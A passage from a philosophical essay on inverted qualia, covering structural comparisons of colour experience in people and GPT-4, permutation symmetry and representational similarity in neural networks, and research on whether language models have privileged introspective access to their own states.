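Kawakita and colleagues are similarly cautious about similarity judgements, treating matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Kawakita's 2024 workshop paper, *Is My "red" Your "red"?*, had put it more strongly in its abstract, saying that one typical person's red "is indeed" another's "from a structural perspective". The journal article says only that the two are "relationally equivalent".

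Matching structures may not even be necessary for two people to have the same experiences. As Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge, ratings may reflect people's concepts and knowledge as well as their experiences, so two people with the same experiences could give different ratings because they think about colours differently.

Structuralists about experience, such as Liu, hold that a quale is nothing more than a place in a pattern of relations. If they are right, and if the ratings capture the relevant relations, two people whose patterns match have the same red. Structuralism also helps researchers decide what to measure next. Kawakita and colleagues propose adding comparisons between the senses, such as how similar a musical tone is to a colour, because each further relation helps to distinguish an experience from all others. Researchers can follow this approach without accepting that qualia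 are only places in a pattern. Its usefulness is not evidence that structuralism is true, since people with private qualia beyond the pattern could give exactly the same ratings.

In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), Kawakita and colleagues compared people's judgements of colour similarity with those of GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. GPT-4's colours matched those of people with typical vision. Only 1.08 per cent of them matched those of colour-blind participants, although the correlation between GPT-4's similarity judgements and theirs was 0.67. Kawakita and colleagues present language models as a reason for caution and do not conclude that GPT-4 has human colour experiences.

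Like the zombie thought experiment, this example concerns whether a structure guarantees any experience, not which experiences conscious beings with that structure have. It is therefore not a counterexample to the structuralist's claim about two conscious people.

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen attacks that claim more directly, responding to a *New Scientist* report that called the findings "the strongest evidence yet" for shared colour experiences. He argues that colours are so closely related that if one person sees red differently from another, she sees every other colour differently too, and the structure of her experience may still be the same. A match in structure would then rule out a difference confined to red, but not a difference across all colours. This is a sound objection to inferring shared experience from shared structure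 alone, though it gives no reason to think that people's experiences differ in this way. A structuralist will reply that if all the relations between colours are the same, nothing remains that could be different. More ratings won't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the same results.

The two kinds of measurement could conflict, as they would for robots A and B. After the double swap, the robots give the same similarity judgement for every pair of colours, so the algorithm would match their colours as well as it would match A's with those of an exact copy. But a program trained to read colours from A's register would classify a tomato seen by B as green, because B stores 42 when it sees one. A structuralist would accept the algorithm's result, while someone who identifies qualia with physical states would accept the program's. For people with typical colour vision, the two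 kinds of evidence so far agree, so both theorists have some reason to think that these people's reds are alike, though the brain evidence covers only three colours and 15 people.

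## Comparing neural networks of the same design

Engineers can build many artificial neural networks with exactly the same architecture and read every internal state of each one, which nobody can do with people. They can then check how far a shared design leads to shared internal states, and whether a network's reports about itself depend on those states. None of these experiments shows that a network has any experience, so none can show that two networks have shared or inverted qualia.

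A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds the results and passes on a signal of its own. Hidden units are those between the input and the output. The architecture determines how many units there are and how they connect, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs.

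### Exchanging two hidden units

Suppose that network A receives the responses L and M of two colour sensors and has two hidden units:

- h₁ = max(0, L − 3)
- h₂ = max(0, M − 3)

Its output is y = h₁ − h₂. It says "red" if y is above 3, "green" if y is below −3, and "yellow" otherwise. (Each hidden unit also has a connection to the other sensor, with a weight of 0.)

An engineer makes network B by swapping the two hidden units along with all their connections. B's unit 1 now responds to M, its unit 2 responds to L, and the output is h₂ − h₁.

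| Object (L, M) | Hidden units in A | Hidden units in B | Output of both | Both say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato (8, 3) | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | 5 | "red" |
| Leaf (3, 8) | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | −5 | "green" |
| Lemon (7, 6) | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 1 | "yellow" |

When B sees a tomato, its hidden units have the same values as A's do when A sees a leaf. One exchange in the connections into the hidden units and another in the connections out of them cancel out, as in the double swap.

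The same is true of any reordering of any number of hidden units. Let x be the input, W the incoming weights, v the outgoing weights, and σ the operation that every hidden unit performs on its total. The original output is vσ(Wx). A reordering P changes the incoming weights to PW and the outgoing weights to vP⁻¹. Since every unit performs the same operation, σ(PWx) = Pσ(Wx), and the new output is

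vP⁻¹σ(PWx) = vP⁻¹Pσ(Wx) = vσ(Wx).

Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change the function it computes, as long as each unit keeps its connections and constants. Three hidden units can be ordered in 6 ways and ten in 3,628,800, so networks of the same design can compute the same function with many different internal codings.

This difference is smaller than the one between robots A and B. No pairing of the robots' single memory cells made their states match, but these networks match unit by unit if unit 1 of one is paired with unit 2 of the other. They are functional duplicates even at the level of single units, and differ only in where each role is carried out. Someone who identifies qualia with physical states could count location as a relevant difference, but would have to explain why it matters. If the two units were made of different materials, the exchange would also change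 which material fills each role, and Rapaport's view would then allow an inversion.

Separately trained networks can differ in this way because training usually starts from random weights. The rule that adjusts the weights does not depend on how the units are numbered. If B starts with A's initial weights but with two units swapped, and both networks receive the same examples in the same order, B will end with A's final weights and the same two units swapped. Networks with unrelated starting weights can differ by more than a swap, dividing the work among their hidden units in other ways. An exact copy cannot differ from the original in any of these ways, because each unit has the same weights as its counterpart.

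Hebishima, Arakaki and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical definition of public language, and modeling of will and consciousness*, claim to have simulated inverted qualia in networks of the same design. They trained a network with 2,903 parameters to reproduce the red, green and blue values of five colours, then trained the same design to turn red, green and blue into their complements. Given pure red, (255, 0, 0), the network produced (229, 33, 36) after the first training and (29, 238, 70) after the second. Hebishima and colleagues interpret these outputs as qualia and say that both observers could still call the colour "red". But nothing in the simulation names colours, and the outputs differ because the training targets did. The simulation shows that one design can learn two functions, whereas undetectable inversion requires networks that compute the same function through different internal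 states.

### Whether different networks can share content

If the same tomato produces (5, 0) in one network and (0, 5) in another, it is unclear whether the two states represent the same thing. The philosopher Paul Churchland held that a network's possible states form a space with one dimension for each hidden unit, and that what a state represents depends on how near it lies to other states. Jerry Fodor, Block's co-author on inverted qualia, and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this explains shared content only if we already know when two networks have the same space. That requires knowing that their dimensions have the same meaning, which is the kind of question the theory was supposed to answer.

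Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can ignore the dimensions and compare distances. Their method has three steps:

1. Show the same samples to both networks and record the states of the hidden units.
2. In each network separately, calculate the distance between every two states.
3. Calculate how strongly the two lists of distances correlate.

In the two-unit example, the tomato and the lemon are √10 apart in both networks, the leaf and the lemon √20, and the tomato and the leaf √50, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. Exchanging the units reflects the space, and reflections, like rotations, leave distances unchanged. Because the method ignores which unit is active, a perfect score between A and B is no evidence against the view that it matters which one is.

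High correlations between separately trained networks are more informative, because the method does not guarantee them. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with three hidden units to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species. Three encodings used measurements of reflected light, written as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity across several units. The fourth used only each sample's number in a list ordered by colour.

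Networks with the same encoding but different starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings of the reflected light were above 0.8, and those involving the list numbers were somewhat lower. In a further experiment with varying numbers of hidden units, networks with one or two failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.93 if they used the same encoding. The correlation between networks that used reflected light and networks that used list numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell thought was most likely due to shorter training. Their evidence is strong for networks with the same encoding but mixed for the rest. They also said that we may be unable to compare experiences even though we can compare neural representations.

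Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work "a decisive answer" to the objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, responded that it answered a different question, because the dimensions it compared correspond to units or neurons, while a theory of content needs dimensions that correspond to properties, such as being heavy or being alive. Similar patterns of activity could have different contents. For example, two people might agree about how hard, black and heavy rocks are, but if one of them also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles, it is doubtful that they have similar concepts of a rock.

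Fodor and Lepore are right that a correlation between distances does not by itself establish shared content. Churchland also needs the premise that a state's content consists in its position among other states, and Liu needs the equivalent premise about qualia. The rock example is a weaker objection in the case of the colour networks, which represent only colour and so have no other beliefs that could change what their states mean. Fodor and Lepore also accept that if physicalism about types of mental state is true, brain states of exactly the same kind have the same content. So their objection applies to networks with similar states but not, on that assumption, to exact copies.

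Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, repeated Laakso and Cottrell's experiments with consistent results and then trained 660 new networks on colour. Among the networks that sorted samples into five hues, the distances between samples had a correlation of about 0.9 across networks, even though the networks had from 2 to 25 hidden units. The correlation fell to 0.66 when Townsend compared only the distances between samples of the same hue. The networks were more alike in how they represented the difference between reds and greens than in how they represented differences among reds.

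Training also mattered more than design. When one group of networks learned to sort the samples by hue and another learned to sort them by lightness, the correlation between the groups was only 0.17. Two agents with the same architecture and sensory input can thus arrange their internal states very differently if they learned different tasks.

Churchland thought that the shapes formed by two networks' states would usually match in only one way, so nobody would need labels to find the match. Like the unsupervised alignment of people's colour judgements, this requires an asymmetrical shape. Townsend compared the networks with a model that spaces the five hues equally around a circle. There are ten ways to map this arrangement onto itself while preserving distances, so distances alone could not determine which point was red. The philosopher Nicholas Shea rejects this approach. He holds that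 a cluster of hidden states gets its content from the outputs it leads to and not from its relations to other clusters, so two networks could represent the same five colours with quite different arrangements of clusters.

Neuroscientists use the same kind of comparison to relate brains to computer models. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced it partly because it is hard to match a model's units to the channels of a brain recording. But Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it can mislead researchers about mechanisms when they compare complex systems. Two systems with a high score arrange the tested stimuli alike, but they might do so for different reasons.

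### Translating one network's states for another

If an engineer connects A's hidden units to B's output wire by wire, the combined network outputs "green" for a tomato, because B's output turns A's state (5, 0) into 0 − 5 = −5. The same thing happened with the cable between the two robots.

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), Luca Moschella and colleagues avoid the problem by describing each state through its similarity to the states that certain shared examples produce. They call these examples anchors. Their measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two states, which is 1 if the states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With the tomato and the leaf as anchors, the lemon has these values:

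- in A, (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.8 for the tomato and (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.6 for the leaf
- in B, (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.8 for the tomato and (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6 for the leaf

Both networks represent the lemon as (0.8, 0.6), so an output stage trained to read these values from one network can read them from the other without further training. Engineers call connecting parts of different networks in this way "stitching".

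*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares the internal spaces from separate trainings of one autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The spaces looked unrelated when they were all plotted with the same two-dimensional projection. When each was plotted with its own projection, they looked alike apart from rotations and reflections. The paper describes the spaces as extrinsically different but intrinsically similar.

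Two papers from 2026 develop the method further. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* presents relative representations as the foundation for a wider set of translation methods, and reports stitching between networks that differed in starting weights, architecture or the language of their training data. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* revises the choice of anchors and the measure of similarity, both of which Moschella and colleagues had left open.

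Successful stitching is better evidence of shared representation than a correlation, because one network can use the other's states. But the anchors are public objects, and the method discards whatever does not affect a state's similarity to them. A defender of inversion can say that if A and B had experiences, their qualia might differ in the discarded part. Stitching shows that communication does not require that part, as Schlick argued about people, but it cannot show whether that part matters for experience.

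### Whether a model has special access to its own states

Robots A and B used their classifiers to form concepts of their own states that neither could share with the other. We could say that a real system has such a concept only if its descriptions of itself depended on its own states in a way that an outsider's descriptions do not. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person notices without watching her own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from her face, her words or physiological measurements.

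The requirement is especially important for language models, which are networks that assign probabilities to possible next words in a text. Their training texts include human discussions of colour and consciousness. A model can therefore produce the sentence "perhaps your red is my green" by drawing on these discussions, not on any state of its own. If an outsider with the same public information could describe the model equally well, the model's self-description is no reason to credit it with a private concept.

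In 2025, Felix Binder and colleagues reported evidence of privileged access. They trained a model to answer questions about what it would do in imagined situations, such as what the second character of its output would be. They then trained another model on records of the first model's behaviour and asked it the same questions about the first model. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests it used information that the records did not contain.

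Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed out that two different models might differ in what they find easy to learn, so a model could predict itself best merely because it resembles itself most. They therefore wanted a comparison with a nearly identical model. Their 21 models, which had between 1.5 and 405 billion adjustable parameters, included seed variants, which have the same design but different random starting weights. They measured each model's preference between two sentences, only one of which is grammatical, in two ways:

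- The direct measure is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P(S) is the probability that the model assigns to sentence S.
- The reported measure comes from questions such as which sentence is better English, and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers.

If model A has privileged access, its reports should fit its own direct preferences better than they fit model B's, even when B is a seed variant of A. But the correlation between reported and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a model, and was not significantly higher there than between seed variants. It was significantly lower only between models that were not closely related. Song and colleagues found the same result when they asked models to choose the next word in ordinary text, nonsense sentences and random word sequences.

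The two studies do not contradict each other. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training and acknowledge that other models or settings might give a positive result. Their test is also limited because the more closely B resembles A, the better it controls for similarity, but the fewer facts are true of A and not of B. They tried to keep an effect detectable by focusing on sentences the models disagreed about and using texts with no correct continuation.

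*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, interprets both results. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models, and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions. But it denies that a model's predictions about itself demonstrate awareness of its own processing. A person might similarly predict that she would enjoy a film by imagining it, without observing how she forms her preferences.

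Jack Lindsey tested introspection more directly by concept injection. An experimenter adds a pattern of activity associated with some concept to a model's internal states, then asks the model whether it detects anything unusual. Because the experimenter causes the change, they can check whether the model's report depends on it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) treats Lindsey's result as a demonstration of privileged access, but the term "content-agnostic" in its title indicates a limitation. If a model can detect that one of its states is unusual but can't identify what the state represents, it is like Simon, who could notice that a word had changed but could not say which word he saw. That ability would not be enough for the model to have a concept of one particular colour experience.

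Other apparent successes have simpler explanations. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that Song and other researchers then found that the model's answer followed the style of the text it had written and not the actual setting, so anyone could have made the same guess by reading the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models predicted their own temperature no better than other models' temperatures. But it also reports that a system that interprets a model's internal states usually works better if it starts as a copy of that model than if it starts from a different one.

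*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment whose results are harder to explain as guesswork. Researchers trained models to make choices according to randomly generated preferences, then asked them in separate conversations how much weight they gave each consideration. The models could not infer the answers from common sense or from their earlier choices. Reports from models without this training were almost uncorrelated with the random weights (0.10 and −0.01). But even accurate reports might come from a stored fact about the model's preferences, which training could have added, rather than from monitoring how it makes a choice. For introspection, the paper therefore requires a second-order computation, one about the model's own processing, as well as privileged access.

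Two other papers look for such a computation inside the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes counting a report as introspective if the model uses some of the same internal machinery to make a decision and to report on it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that, in models that learned to report low-level internal signals, the components that detect anomalies also contribute to these reports. It takes no position on whether models have privileged access without such training, and suggests training a separate model to predict the reports as a test. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed.

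A positive result would not give a model a concept that only it could apply. Suppose model A passes every test of privileged access against outsiders, and an engineer makes an exact copy of it. When both receive the same question, they are in the same internal states and give the same report, so A's report describes the copy as accurately as A. No test that compares the accuracy of predictions could find an advantage for A over the copy. Sloman and Chrisley could still say that each report concerns only the model that produced it, but these experiments could not measure that difference.
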